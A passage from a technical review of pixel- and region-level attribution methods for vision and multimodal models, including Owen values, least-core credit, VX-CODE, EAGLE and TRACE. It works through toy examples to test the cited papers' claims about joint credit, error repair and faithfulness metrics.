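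The distortion is small here because the three-way effect is small. If the model output 0.90 with all three regions present and 0 with any fewer, the grouping {A, C} and {B} would give B 0.45 and A 0.225 (author's arithmetic). A poorly chosen grouping can thus give one region twice the credit of another that contributes equally.

### When a group and its members disagree

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, call a mismatch like the one between 0.70 and 0.667 a conflict of attributions. To explain it, they divide the model's response into AND and OR interactions. An AND interaction, like a Harsanyi dividend, has an effect only when all its members are visible, while an OR interaction has an effect when at least one is.

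The calculation splits v into two parts, v_and and v_or, which add up to v. The dividends of v_and are the AND interactions, and the OR interactions are

I_or(S) = −Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |L|} v_or(N without L)

Many splits reproduce the model's output equally well, so the software searches for the one with the smallest total interaction strength. For the two identical stop signs, D and E, AND interactions alone require three terms: 0.8 for D, 0.8 for E and −0.8 for the pair. A single OR interaction of 0.8 reproduces the same output and is much easier to read as "either sign is enough".

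Zheng and colleagues then define their own score for a group. It takes a share of every interaction whose group T contains all of S:

φ(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (|S| / |T|) · [I_and(T) + I_or(T)]

For A and B, with AND interactions only, this gives 0.70 − 0.133 = 0.567 (author's arithmetic). The Shapley values of A and B add up to 0.10 more because they also include the solo effects of A and B, which are 0.05 each. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in general, φ(S) differs from the sum of the members' Shapley values only through interactions that contain some but not all members of S.

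The theorem is correct for φ, but it doesn't explain why 0.667 becomes 0.70 when the analyst treats the sign as one unit. The solo effects count in full either way. The change comes from the −0.20 interaction, which contains both A and B and so causes no conflict according to the theorem. For ordinary Shapley values, merging S changes its total credit only through interactions that contain at least two members of S and at least one region outside it (author's derivation).

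φ also behaves oddly as a measure of credit. If a group contains one region that never affects the model, φ is 0 for the whole group, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a patch of irrelevant sky to the stop sign would therefore erase the sign's credit, while the Owen value would still give the group 0.70. And for D and E together, φ is −0.8 with AND interactions and +0.8 with the OR interaction, so it depends on how the software splits v (author's arithmetic).

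### Three tests of a group

The more useful part of the paper is three tests for whether a group works as a unit in the model, each scored from 0 to 1.

- Q(S) adds up the strengths of the interactions that contain all of S and divides by the total for every interaction that touches S. Each interaction counts in proportion to the share of its members that belong to S, and its sign doesn't matter.
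- R′(i) does the same for a single member i.
- R(i) compares i's equal share of φ(S) with the rest of i's Shapley value. Positive and negative effects can cancel within each part.

On the stop sign, with AND interactions only, the tests separate the sensible group from the bad one very clearly (author's arithmetic):

| Group | Q | R′ for each member | R for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (whole sign) | 0.89 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.85, 0.85 |
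| A and C (half the sign and the pole) | 0.16 | 0.14, 0.18 | 0.14, 0.18 |

Zheng and colleagues first checked the tests on small networks, each trained to reproduce one of 20 artificial functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.948 for groups that the true interactions always kept whole, 0.590 for groups that they sometimes split, and 0.013 for groups that they always split.

They then turned to real tasks. For the language model BERT-large, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" in a film review had a Q of 0.743. The words "rivaling blair", which include only half of the name "Blair Witch", scored 0.425. These scores come from two chosen sentences, and there is no stated cut-off between a good group and a bad one.

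For images, they picked ten regions by hand in pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested two convolutional networks. Groups that formed a recognisable part, such as a horse's head, scored higher than random groups. But the recognisable groups were made of neighbouring regions, and Singhvi and colleagues found in Vision Transformers that nearby pixels tend to interact more, so random groups of adjacent regions would be a fairer comparison.

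The last experiment computed φ for groups of stones in the board game Go, using the network with which the program KataGo evaluates positions. Five expert players compared the results with their own intuition. They did not recognise some of the shapes that affected the network's output. Similarly, a group of image regions that looks natural to a person may not be a unit for the model.

The limit is ten regions or stones because finding every interaction among ten regions takes 1,024 model runs, and each additional region doubles that number. The tests are practical for checking a few suspect groups after a search, with everything else held fixed.

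### ShapBPT: a tree of similar colours

Groups can also contain smaller groups. A photograph might divide into a car and a background, the car into wheels and body, and each wheel into tyre and hub. The Owen value extends to such a tree by applying the same rule at every level. If a segment T splits into T₁ and T₂, region i lies in T₁, and Q is everything already visible, then

Ω(i; Q, T) = ½ Ω(i; Q, T₁) + ½ Ω(i; Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

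The method gives half the weight to contexts where the sibling segment is hidden and half to contexts where it is visible. If a segment has no further splits, the method measures the segment's marginal gain and divides it equally among the segment's pixels.

The widely used SHAP software builds its tree by cutting the picture in half along its longer side, then cutting each half again, whatever the picture contains. A stop sign in the middle of a photograph may lose its unity at the first cut. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, use a binary partition tree instead, which grows from the image's own colours. Every pixel starts as its own region. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance, until a single region covers the image:

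distance = (colour range)² × area × √perimeter

All three quantities describe the region that the merger would create. The first factor is the sum of the squared ranges of red, green and blue. The area factor keeps the tree balanced, so that one region doesn't absorb the others one pixel at a time.

The explanation then works down from the whole image. Splitting a segment takes two model runs in each context, and the number of contexts doubles with each level. By the published recurrence, five full levels take 682 runs and yield only 32 segments, and a sixth level brings the total to 2,730 (author's arithmetic). ShapBPT therefore works with a fixed budget, usually 100, 500 or 1,000 runs. According to the paper's text, it uses these runs on the segments with the most credit. The published pseudocode instead ranks segments by a weight that halves with every split, which would refine the tree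 level by level regardless of credit.

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven combinations of model and data. These include a ResNet-50 on 574 ImageNet photographs, two Vision Transformers on about 600 each, an object detector on 274 photographs from MS COCO, and a defect detector on 280 pictures of hazelnuts. They report that ShapBPT generally beats SHAP's rectangular tree, LIME and several gradient methods, often with only 100 runs. On ResNet-50, however, the rectangular tree did slightly better on insertion, though ShapBPT did better on deletion.

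Two of their four measures compare the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object, which gives the colour tree a built-in advantage. Pixels in an unsplit segment all get the same credit, so a crisp edge on the map can come from the photograph's colours even if that edge doesn't affect the model's decision. On a sample of 100 photographs, removing colour from the distance formula reduced the best overlap with the outline by 24.4%, compared with 3.8% for removing the perimeter.

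One of the seven experiments replaces the neural network with an ideal model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the right answer is known. But this model has no interactions, so every tree would give the same values if fully expanded. The test therefore measures how quickly a tree isolates the object and can't show whether it divides joint credit sensibly.

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four photographs by how helpful they were. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangular tree in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangular tree was statistically significant, but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not significant at the usual 5% level. These rankings don't show whether the maps are faithful to the model, since an unfaithful map can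 still be easy to read.

For crediting joint contributions, the main weakness is that the tree groups regions by colour. The two halves of a red sign will probably merge early, as they should. But a duck and the sea differ in colour, so they may merge only near the top, even if the model combines them strongly.

### O-Shap: edges first, then attributions

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that the quality of the Owen value is limited by the quality of its segments, and that both rectangles and SLIC superpixels can cut objects up or join unrelated areas. They require the segmentation to have what they call the T-property, which keeps coarse and fine segments consistent. An edge detector produces the coarse layer. A second algorithm treats small regions as points in a graph and merges them to form the finer layers, using link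 weights that take attributions into account. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting segmentation has the T-property.

ShapBPT's tree depends only on the photograph, so two classifiers can share it and an analyst can compare their maps segment by segment. O-Shap's finer layers also depend on attributions, and therefore on the model. This might put regions that the model uses together into the same group even when their colours differ. But the groups and the credit then depend on each other, and it becomes harder to compare two models.

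Zhou and colleagues tested their method against seven variants of SHAP on five image datasets and one tabular dataset, and report more precise and coherent attributions in less time. They also calculate that a balanced hierarchy reduces the computation from exponential in the number of pixels to between the square and the cube of that number. Even the square is about 2.5 billion for the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image (author's arithmetic), so any practical version has to stop at segments much larger than single pixels, as ShapBPT does.

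The theoretical case for O-Shap is weaker than the case for good segments. Zhou and colleagues object to the Shapley rule that a region which never changes the output gets no credit, because they think it denies credit to pixels whose neighbours can replace them. But the rule applies only to a region that adds nothing in *any* context. The Shapley value gives each of the two identical signs 0.4, even though each adds nothing when the other is visible.

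They replace this rule with one for whole groups, limit symmetry to regions in the same group, and state that only the Owen value meets the resulting conditions. This isn't true as stated. A method could share credit among groups by Shapley value and then divide each group's total equally among its members, whether or not they are relevant. This method meets all four conditions, yet if half a stop sign shared a group with a patch of sky, the sky would get as much credit as that half of the sign (author's derivation). Owen's original conditions rule out this method because they keep the rule about individual regions.

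### The least core

The Shapley and Owen values both average over contexts. The least core, another idea from game theory, sets a minimum for every group instead. Write x(S) for the total credit of the regions in S. Ideally each group would get at least what it achieves alone, so that x(S) ≥ v(S), while all the credits add up to v(N). This is often impossible. The least core therefore allows every group to fall short by up to ε, and makes ε as small as it can:

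minimise ε, subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every group S

In the stop-sign image, the whole sign achieves 0.80 alone and the pole 0.30, which add up to 1.10, but the total to share is only 0.90. The smallest possible ε is 0.10, which leaves 0.70 for the sign and 0.20 for the pole. These are the Owen values for the groups {A, B} and {C}, although the analyst didn't specify any groups.

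The agreement has a simple explanation. Applying the minimum to the rest of the image also sets a maximum for S:

v(S) − ε ≤ x(S) ≤ leave-out effect of S + ε

When S and the rest of the image are the pair that determines ε, both limits equal the average of the group value and the leave-out effect, which is half the two-sided score J(S), here 1.40/2 = 0.70 (author's derivation).

The least core barely constrains how credit is split within the sign. A can get anything from 0.05 to 0.65, as long as B gets the rest of the 0.70. To draw a map, software needs an extra rule, such as choosing the allocation with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each half 0.35.

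The full range of least-core allocations can be more informative than any single one. For the model "A and B, or C and D", every least-core allocation gives A and B a total of 0.5, split in any way. For "A or B, and C or D", A and B always get equal amounts, but their total can vary from 0 to 1. Shapley values and the smallest-squares rule both give each region 0.25 in both models, so neither method distinguishes the models (author's arithmetic).

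### Credit for a distraction

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, use the least core to handle image features that help the model when it sees fragments of an image but hurt it when it sees the whole image. They call a group a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image lowers the score for the class being considered. In their controlled experiment, a red marker appears in every dog picture, some cat pictures and no bird pictures. The model learns to associate the marker with dogs, so the marker can lower the "cat" score of a cat picture without changing the model's answer.

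The Shapley value may still give such a marker positive credit, because it averages in the small contexts where the marker helped. The least core can't give a group more than its leave-out effect plus ε, and a distractor's leave-out effect is negative. Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. In its simplest form, the Shapley value exceeds the least-core credit by at least

(average marginal gain) − (marginal gain in the full image) − ε

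However, a distractor that raises the score when shown alone also raises ε. Suppose two parts of a cat each add 3 to the score. A distracting marker adds 2 to an empty image, adds nothing beside one part of the cat, and subtracts 1 beside both. The least core gives the marker 0.50, which is more than its Shapley value of 0.33 (author's arithmetic).

The guarantee is useful only if the marker's gain stays high through most context sizes and falls late. If the gain falls linearly and the hidden image scores 0, the guaranteed difference between the Shapley value and the least core is zero or less (author's derivation). Nagarajan and colleagues describe the decline in their experiments as nearly linear. They also report that Shapley values and other methods often credit distractors more than the least core does, both in the marker experiment and on Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with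 labelled spurious features. The guarantee can explain little of that result, which must depend on other properties of those images and models.

The least core is also hard to compute, because it has one condition for every possible group. Sampling some of the conditions makes it feasible, but Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Kera and others in which sampling made harmful features harder to identify. An analyst who suspects that a particular region is a distractor can start by measuring its leave-out effect, which takes only one extra run and is negative for a distractor by definition.

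### Models that choose their own groups

All the methods so far explain a model that someone has already trained. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, change the model so that its prediction *is* a sum over groups:

f(x) = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + c_m y_m

Here y_k is the output of a frozen, ordinary pre-trained network given only group k, and c_k is the group's weight. A trainable attention module forms the groups by scoring the image's patches separately for each group and keeping the top 20%. A second attention module sets the weights and gives many groups a weight of exactly 0. The two modules learn from the correct labels alone, so nobody has to mark useful groups by hand.

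You and colleagues justify the groups with a proof about functions built from products of features. A model that adds up one contribution per feature can't match such a function when features are inserted or deleted, but a model with one group per product can match it perfectly. The stop-sign table is a function of this kind with five non-zero dividends, so it needs five groups: A, B, C, AB and ABC. You and colleagues also find that the total error of the one-feature-at-a-time model grows exponentially with the number of features. Some of that growth is automatic, because the total covers all subsets of features and each new feature doubles the number of subsets.

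*Sum-of-Parts* reports the best performance among models with built-in explanations of this kind, in tests with up to 20 groups on ImageNet photographs, simulated maps of the universe and a reading-comprehension task. The choice of groups matters a great deal. On the photographs, the unrestricted Vision Transformer had an error rate of 9.7%, which rose to 32.7% when it was given only the 20% of patches that LIME ranked highest.

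The contributions c_k y_k add up exactly to the prediction because the model computes its prediction by summing them. Shapley values for an ordinary network also have a fixed total, the model's output minus its output for the hidden image, but the network doesn't compute its output by adding them. The contributions c_k y_k apply to the unaltered image. If an analyst hides one patch, the attention modules may produce different groups and weights, so subtracting a group's contribution doesn't predict the model's output without that group. The explanation also applies to the new combined model, and the original network may use the full image differently.

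The groups don't show how the frozen network uses the regions inside them. A group that contains both duck and sea may score well because the network combines them, or because the duck is enough and the sea was only included to fill the 20%. Running the frozen network on the duck and the sea separately would help distinguish these cases, as it would for the group that MoXI found.

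## Explaining detectors, vision-language models and wrong predictions

A detector returns labeled boxes and a chatbot returns a sentence, so neither has a single class score to use as v(S). The analyst has to choose a number that measures the part of the output being explained. The searches and interaction formulas from the earlier sections then still work, but the choice of number can itself create interactions.

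### One score for a box and a label

An object detector proposes a large number of boxes, each with a probability for every class, and then discards most of them. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, explain one detection by comparing it with the proposals that the detector makes when only S is visible:

v(S) = max over proposals of IoU(b, b₀) · cos(p, p₀)

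Here b₀ is the box of the original detection and p₀ is its class probabilities, and b and p are the same quantities for a proposal. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The formula comes from D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors.

The full image always scores 1 because the original detection is among its proposals. So v measures how well a masked image reproduces the detection, whether or not the detection was correct.

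Cosine similarity also doesn't reflect how confident the detector is. Suppose a detector whose class probabilities needn't add up to 1 gives the original detection 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat", and gives a proposal on the masked image 0.18 and 0.01. The two lists are proportional, so their cosine is 1 (author's arithmetic), although a detector would probably discard such a weak proposal.

Multiplying the two parts can produce synergy where the regions do separate jobs. In this fictional example, a person's head tells the detector what the object is, and the feet tell it where the box should end:

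| Visible regions | none | head | feet | head and feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box overlap | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Class agreement | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| v | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The interaction is 0.49 for v, but 0 for both the overlap and the class agreement (author's arithmetic). The 0.49 is correct because the detection needs both regions, but the detector didn't have to combine them to determine either the box or the label. An analyst who finds synergy in a detection should recompute the interaction separately for the overlap and the class agreement, which takes no extra model runs. Yamauchi and colleagues also explain boxes and classes separately.

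### Visual Precision Search

*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024; CVPR 2025) extended the search behind LiMA to models that find objects from a text description, such as Grounding DINO. According to Gu and colleagues, the method ranks regions greedily by the two-sided score.

With 100 regions, a full greedy ordering takes 10,100 runs of the detector (author's arithmetic). Gu and colleagues therefore tested PhaseWin as a replacement on Grounding DINO and Florence-2. They used MS COCO and LVIS for detection, and RefCOCO for finding the object a phrase refers to. They report that PhaseWin stays close to greedy search in faithfulness while needing substantially fewer runs.

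### VX-CODE: adding several patches at once

VX-CODE (Yamauchi et al., CVPR 2026) divides the image into patches and adds r of them at each step, choosing those that, together with the patches already visible, give the highest v. With r = 1, this is MoXI's greedy search applied to a detector's score. Like MoXI, VX-CODE builds one order by adding patches and another by removing them.

A larger r solves greedy search's problem with the stop sign. With r = 2, the search compares pairs of regions from the start, so the two halves of the sign score higher than any pair that includes the pole. It would also find one of the two divided signs in its first step.

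Comparing every set is slow, so VX-CODE takes two shortcuts when r is 2 or more. It considers only the 30 patches with the largest individual effects, which leaves 435 pairs or 4,060 triples per step (author's arithmetic). It also switches to adding patches one at a time once it has placed 10% of them. On 50 detections with r = 2, the shortcuts cut the time from 768 to 96 seconds per detection and changed the insertion and deletion scores by at most 0.004.

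Choosing the 30 patches by individual effect brings back the weakness that the larger r was supposed to remove. If the four half signs were among 49 regions and nothing else mattered, all 49 would have an individual effect of zero, so the choice among them would be random. A random choice of 30 would contain a complete sign only 61% of the time (author's arithmetic). The benchmark result suggests that such cases are rare in ordinary photographs, or at least have little effect on the average.

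Yamauchi and colleagues describe each step as maximising a sum of Shapley values and interactions. For r = 1, the interaction is the usual one between a patch and the group. For larger sets, they define it as the value of the set minus the values of all its smaller subsets, which counts the same contributions repeatedly. Three independent regions worth 0.30 each would get an interaction of 0.90 − 0.90 − 1.80 = −1.80, whereas the Harsanyi dividend correctly gives 0 (author's arithmetic). This doesn't affect which patches VX-CODE selects, because the search uses only v, but it makes those numbers unsuitable to report as measured interactions.

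They also propose the π*-index, which gives each patch its marginal gain in the best order, the one with the highest total v over all steps. For the stop sign, the best order starts with the two halves. The first half gets 0.05, the second 0.75 and the pole 0.10 (author's arithmetic). These values add up to the full score, but the index gives two interchangeable halves very different credit, as the changes in J did in the greedy heat map.

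### How much the larger sets help

The table compares VX-CODE with SSGrad-CAM++, a gradient heat map for detectors and the strongest earlier method in these tests. DETR and Faster R-CNN are detectors, and PASCAL VOC is another collection of labelled photographs. Each cell gives insertion AUC, then deletion AUC. The first four rows use 1,000 detections each, and the last two use 200 errors each from DETR on MS COCO.

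| Test | SSGrad-CAM++ | VX-CODE, r = 1 | VX-CODE, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, MS COCO | 0.871 / 0.114 | 0.904 / 0.053 | 0.909 / 0.052 |
| Faster R-CNN, MS COCO | 0.900 / 0.126 | 0.912 / 0.072 | 0.922 / 0.067 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | 0.813 / 0.166 | 0.841 / 0.073 | 0.838 / 0.067 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 0.890 / 0.140 | 0.827 / 0.067 | 0.850 / 0.063 |
| Right box, wrong label | 0.647 / 0.220 | 0.707 / 0.177 | 0.738 / 0.168 |
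| Inaccurate box | 0.766 / 0.120 | 0.780 / 0.079 | 0.787 / 0.078 |

Using one patch at a time gives most of the advantage in five of the six tests. For DETR on MS COCO, the difference between insertion and deletion rises from 0.757 to 0.851 with r = 1, and only to 0.857 with r = 3. The exception is Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, where one patch at a time raises the difference only from 0.750 to 0.760, and larger sets raise it to 0.787. In absolute terms, larger sets help most with wrong labels, where they add 0.040 (author's arithmetic). Perhaps mislabelled objects depend more on particular combinations of patches, though 200 cases from one detector are weak evidence.

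VX-CODE also beat Visual Precision Search on 100 detections by Grounding DINO, scoring 0.962 versus 0.946 on insertion and 0.211 versus 0.300 on deletion. I would discount the deletion result in particular, because VX-CODE uses an order built specifically for deletion, while Visual Precision Search uses one order for both tests.

### The surfboard and the sea

In one photograph, VX-CODE's insertion search selects both a surfboard and the sea around it, while the competing methods mark almost only the board. VX-CODE's deletion search selects only the board. The insertion result closely resembles MoXI's with the duck, and it leaves open the same question of whether the sea adds more evidence when the board is present or adds evidence independently.

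Another possibility for a detector is that the sea helps show where the board ends, which would improve the box without affecting the label. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by testing four versions of the image (with neither, only the board, only the sea, and both) and recording box overlap and class agreement separately.

An experiment with a planted cue gives firmer evidence that VX-CODE finds things outside the object. Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on photographs, 70% of which had a small square just outside the upper right corner of the object's bounding box. In their example image of an aeroplane, VX-CODE selected both the aeroplane and the square. Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE marked only the square, and SSGrad-CAM++ marked nearly the whole box. The square was the same for every class, so it could have helped the detector place the box but not choose the label.

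### Scoring the words of an answer

Multimodal language models take an image and a text prompt and write an answer one token at a time. Each token's probability depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduced EAGLE, which explains any chosen tokens of an answer. It first records the answer to the full image, then keeps that text fixed and adds up the probabilities of the chosen tokens when only S is visible:

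v(S) = Σ_t P(y_t | S, prompt, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. EAGLE adds a necessity score, which sums 1 − P over the same tokens with S hidden. The total differs from the two-sided score J(S) only by a constant, and the search is the familiar greedy one on SLICO regions. Unlike FIXLIP, EAGLE doesn't measure which word interacts with which patch, but an analyst can run it separately for each word.

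Keeping the text fixed makes the scores comparable across masked images, but it also lets the model use earlier words to predict later ones. One of the paper's captions describes a cat "perched on a banana tree with green bananas". Because "banana tree" comes before "bananas", the model may find "bananas" likely even if every banana in the photograph is hidden. The tokeniser also splits "perched" into "per" and "ched", and the model hardly needs the image to predict the second piece. When a whole sentence is scored, such tokens add a nearly constant amount to v and make the regions look less important than they are.

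### Language habits or visual evidence

EAGLE tries to identify those tokens with an influence score. As the search reveals regions in order, it records each token's probability and adds up how far the probability is above its lowest point:

influence(t) = Σ_r [P_t(r) − min_j P_t(j)]

Here P_t(r) is the probability of token t with the first r regions visible. A score near zero means the probability barely changes, which suggests that the token comes from language habits. Chen and colleagues prefer this score to comparing the image with a blank one, because a probability can rise and then fall as regions appear, so it may be similar for the blank and full images.

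The sum starts after the first region, which can cause a serious error. If a word's probability is 0.05 with the image hidden, rises to 0.95 when the first region appears, and stays there, the influence score is 0. The method would then attribute the word to language habits, although a single region decided it. Including the hidden-image probability in the minimum would fix this (author's derivation).

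The algorithm in the supplement uses a different formula, which adds up how far the probability is below its highest point. Both formulas give 0 for a flat curve, but they can rank other tokens in opposite orders. With ten regions, a token whose probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the second region scores 7.2 by the main formula and 0.8 by the supplement's. If the jump comes at the tenth region, the scores swap (author's arithmetic). Anyone comparing influence scores across papers should check which formula the software uses.

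### What EAGLE gains

On captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE scored 0.7006 on insertion and 0.4597 on deletion. The gradient methods LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ both scored about 0.560 on insertion, and 0.5464 and 0.5072 respectively on deletion. EAGLE needs much less memory than IGOS++ (18 GB versus 97 GB) but takes far longer per caption (436 seconds versus 63 seconds).

Chen and colleagues report average insertion gains of 20.0% for captions and 20.6% for visual question answering. The caption figure covers every token, but the question-answering figure matches the results for "sensitive" tokens only, those whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is hidden. Over every token, the average gain in question answering is 5.3% (calculated here from the gains reported for three models). The smaller gain is unsurprising, because much of an answer follows from the question and from grammar.

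For single words that name objects, the comparison includes TAM, which builds its maps from the model's internal activations. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the highest point of EAGLE's map fell inside the object's box 78% of the time, compared with 67% for IGOS++ and 54% for TAM. EAGLE scored 0.8109 on the insertion metric, and TAM scored 0.5768.

The benefit of the leave-out effect for insertion varies between tasks. Removing the collaboration term from LiMA sharply reduced insertion. Removing the necessity score from EAGLE lowers insertion only from 0.7006 to 0.6981, although it worsens deletion from 0.4597 to 0.5253. The drop in insertion may be small because a caption's score adds up many words. A region that supports one word counts immediately, so the search depends less on early credit for incomplete groups.

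### Explaining an error or restoring the right answer

When a model makes a mistake, the explanation depends on which answer's score is used as v. The search finds regions that support the error if v is the score for the wrong answer, and regions that would support a correct decision, which may be quite different, if v is the score for the right one. In one example from Yamauchi and colleagues, a detector labels a dog as a bird, and VX-CODE finds that the sky contributes to "bird". A search for "dog" would presumably select the dog's face and leave out the sky.

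With only two possible answers, the two searches contain the same information. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, then

J_no(S) = 1 − J_yes(S)

so the group that most supports one answer least supports the other (author's derivation). With a thousand classes this no longer holds, because evidence against one wrong class may benefit a third class instead of the right one.

Gu and colleagues test both targets on misclassified ImageNet photographs, under the names Cause and Repair. Plain greedy search on ResNet-101 reached an insertion AUC of 0.7390 for Cause. For Repair, they emphasise the correct class's highest score as regions appear, which averaged 0.7758. Every curve ends with the full photograph, so the correct class's average score there can't have been above the weakest method's average peak of 0.2638. Hiding part of these photographs therefore raised the correct class's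 score by at least 0.51 on average (author's arithmetic). On CLIP ViT-L/14, starting the search with TRACE increased the average peak from 0.8009 to 0.8190.

LiMA's experiments on misclassified images support the same conclusion. These results show that the photographs contain usable evidence for the right class, but not that the evidence is specific to that class, since a search might find fragments that support many other classes too. Running the same search for a few random classes would show how high the score can go when the picture contains no object of the target class.

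### What counts as a repair

RePOPE is a corrected version of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Chen and colleagues applied EAGLE to questions that a model had answered wrongly, either with "yes" for an absent object or "no" for a present one. They took the probability of the right answer as v, considering only the first token and only "Yes" and "No". They counted an error as corrected if hiding at most 10% of the regions produced the right answer. EAGLE corrected 74% to 80% of errors, depending on the model, while the best competing method for each model corrected 35% to 42%.

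TRACE's repair is much less gentle. It selects 10 of 64 regions and shows the model only those, so it hides about 84% of the regions. A case counts as repaired if the model then gives the right answer. Greedy search and the heat maps get an easier test, since they pass if any point along their curve gives the right answer:

| Method | What must work | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
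| TRACE | one mask | 255 of 270 (94.44%) | 288 of 300 (96.00%) |
| CoPAIR | one mask | 228 of 270 | 248 of 300 |
| Greedy search | any point on the curve | 268 of 270 | 298 of 300 |
| IGOS++ | any point on the curve | 196 of 270 | 211 of 300 |
| LLaVA-CAM | any point on the curve | 188 of 270 | 205 of 300 |

Under EAGLE's protocol, which Gu and colleagues follow, the percentages cover only questions that the model first got wrong, so they don't measure accuracy on RePOPE. Gu and colleagues give the totals, 270 and 300, but not how they selected these cases or how many were false "yes" answers.

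TRACE also requires the right answer in advance, because it searches for the mask that makes that answer most likely. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who knows that the model is wrong already knows the right answer. The masks are therefore useful for diagnosis, but a deployed system couldn't use them to detect its mistakes.

### Whether a repair reveals the cause

The split between false "yes" and false "no" answers matters because hiding most of a photograph tends to make a model answer "no". If a model wrongly reports a cup, showing it any 10 regions without a cup may be enough to correct the answer. Getting it to detect an object it had missed is a stronger result, since the visible regions must then contain some evidence for that object.

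The search is also likely to succeed because it tries many masks. If only 5% of random masks gave the right answer, 160 independent tries would include at least one success more than 99.9% of the time (author's arithmetic). TRACE keeps the mask with the highest probability for the right answer, and the repair test judges that mask by almost the same criterion.

LLaVA-CAM's results suggest that repairs are easy to find. For the right answer on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its insertion AUC was 0.3745 and its deletion AUC 0.3919, so its ranking was no better on average than the same ranking reversed. Yet in 70% of cases, some point on its curve repaired the error. A ranking with almost no information about the error can apparently correct most errors given enough attempts. Three simple controls are missing: an entirely hidden image, random masks of 10 regions, and random orderings.

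Hiding only a few regions gives better evidence about the cause of an error, because nearly everything else stays the same. EAGLE's examples are often plausible. In one, a reflective area that looks like a phone screen leads Qwen2.5-VL to report a phone, and in another, a shape like a surfboard leads LLaVA to report a snowboard. If hiding such an area corrects the answer, the error depended on that area, at least in that photograph and with the fill used to hide it.

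The fill used for the mask can still cause the corrected answer. In one of EAGLE's examples, Qwen2.5-VL's first answer is that there is no truck in the picture. After masking, its answer is that there is one, partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". The mask may have removed something misleading, or the black shape may have suggested a hidden vehicle. Repeating the test with a blurred or inpainted patch would help decide between these explanations.

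A suspected region should also be tested by replacing it and by adding it to other images. If the sky caused the detector to label a dog as a bird, replacing the sky should restore the label "dog", and putting the same sky behind other dogs should produce more "bird" labels. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the detector learned this association because bird photographs often contain sky. Their map supports the idea that the sky mattered in that photograph, but testing the claim about training requires the experiment with other dogs and, ideally, a detector trained on birds without sky.

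## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

A mask can correct a wrong answer, as TRACE's masks do, without identifying what caused the error. Most attribution papers therefore use insertion and deletion AUC, and the search methods usually score best on both. Those scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness when the test closely resembles the search.

### Searching for what the test measures

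Take an image whose regions are all the same size, and let S_t be the first t regions of a ranking. In the two-sided score J(S_t), the group value v(S_t) is the height of the insertion curve after t regions, and v(N without S_t), which the score subtracts, is the height of the deletion curve. Averaged along the whole ranking, this gives

area under the J curve = insertion AUC − deletion AUC + v(N)

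For the stop sign in the order A, B, C, the result is 0.433 − 0.367 + 0.90 = 0.967 (author's derivation). A greedy search on J raises this curve as far as it can at each step, so it directly optimizes the quantity that the benchmark reports. Gu and colleagues use class probability for both the search and the test, and call greedy search the "strongest raw optimizer for the insertion/deletion protocol". LiMA's search matches the test less closely because it mostly compares features and weights the two sides four to one. But LiMA also fills hidden regions with black in both.

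The two runs that score S_t use the same masked images as the two curves, so anyone who saved the results could draw both curves without running the model again.

Chen and colleagues define faithfulness by these same interventions, so by their definition it is legitimate to search for a ranking that does well on them. The curves show the model's actual outputs. If ten regions bring the class probability to 0.9, they are sufficient under that fill, regardless of how they were found.

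This is a good answer to the charge that the scores are meaningless, but they could still be inflated. Suppose 49 candidate regions are equally useful, and masking artifacts shift each one's measured response by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring candidate will be about 0.11 above the average by luck alone (author's arithmetic). The search picks that candidate, and the test then counts the same 0.11 as faithfulness because it uses the same masked image. Methods that don't use the masked images to choose regions don't have their scores inflated in this way.

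As with overfitting in machine learning, the remedy is to test on something the search didn't use. An analyst can rank the regions with black as the fill and then draw the curves with blur or a mean colour. If a method's lead disappears under the new fill, it depended mostly on the old one. MoXI kept its lead in similar tests with fog and random noise.

Even an accurate insertion curve shows little about joint effects. When the regions are inserted in the order A, B, C, the stop sign's curve rises from 0 to 0.05, then 0.80, then 0.90. A model with no interactions, in which the three regions contribute 0.05, 0.75 and 0.10, would produce the same curve in that order (author's arithmetic). To tell the two models apart, an analyst needs the score for B alone, which the curve doesn't include.

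### Three measures and three winners

Chen and colleagues also report μFidelity, which tests the scores on the map instead of the order of the regions. It hides random groups of regions and checks whether the groups with high total scores are the ones whose loss hurts most:

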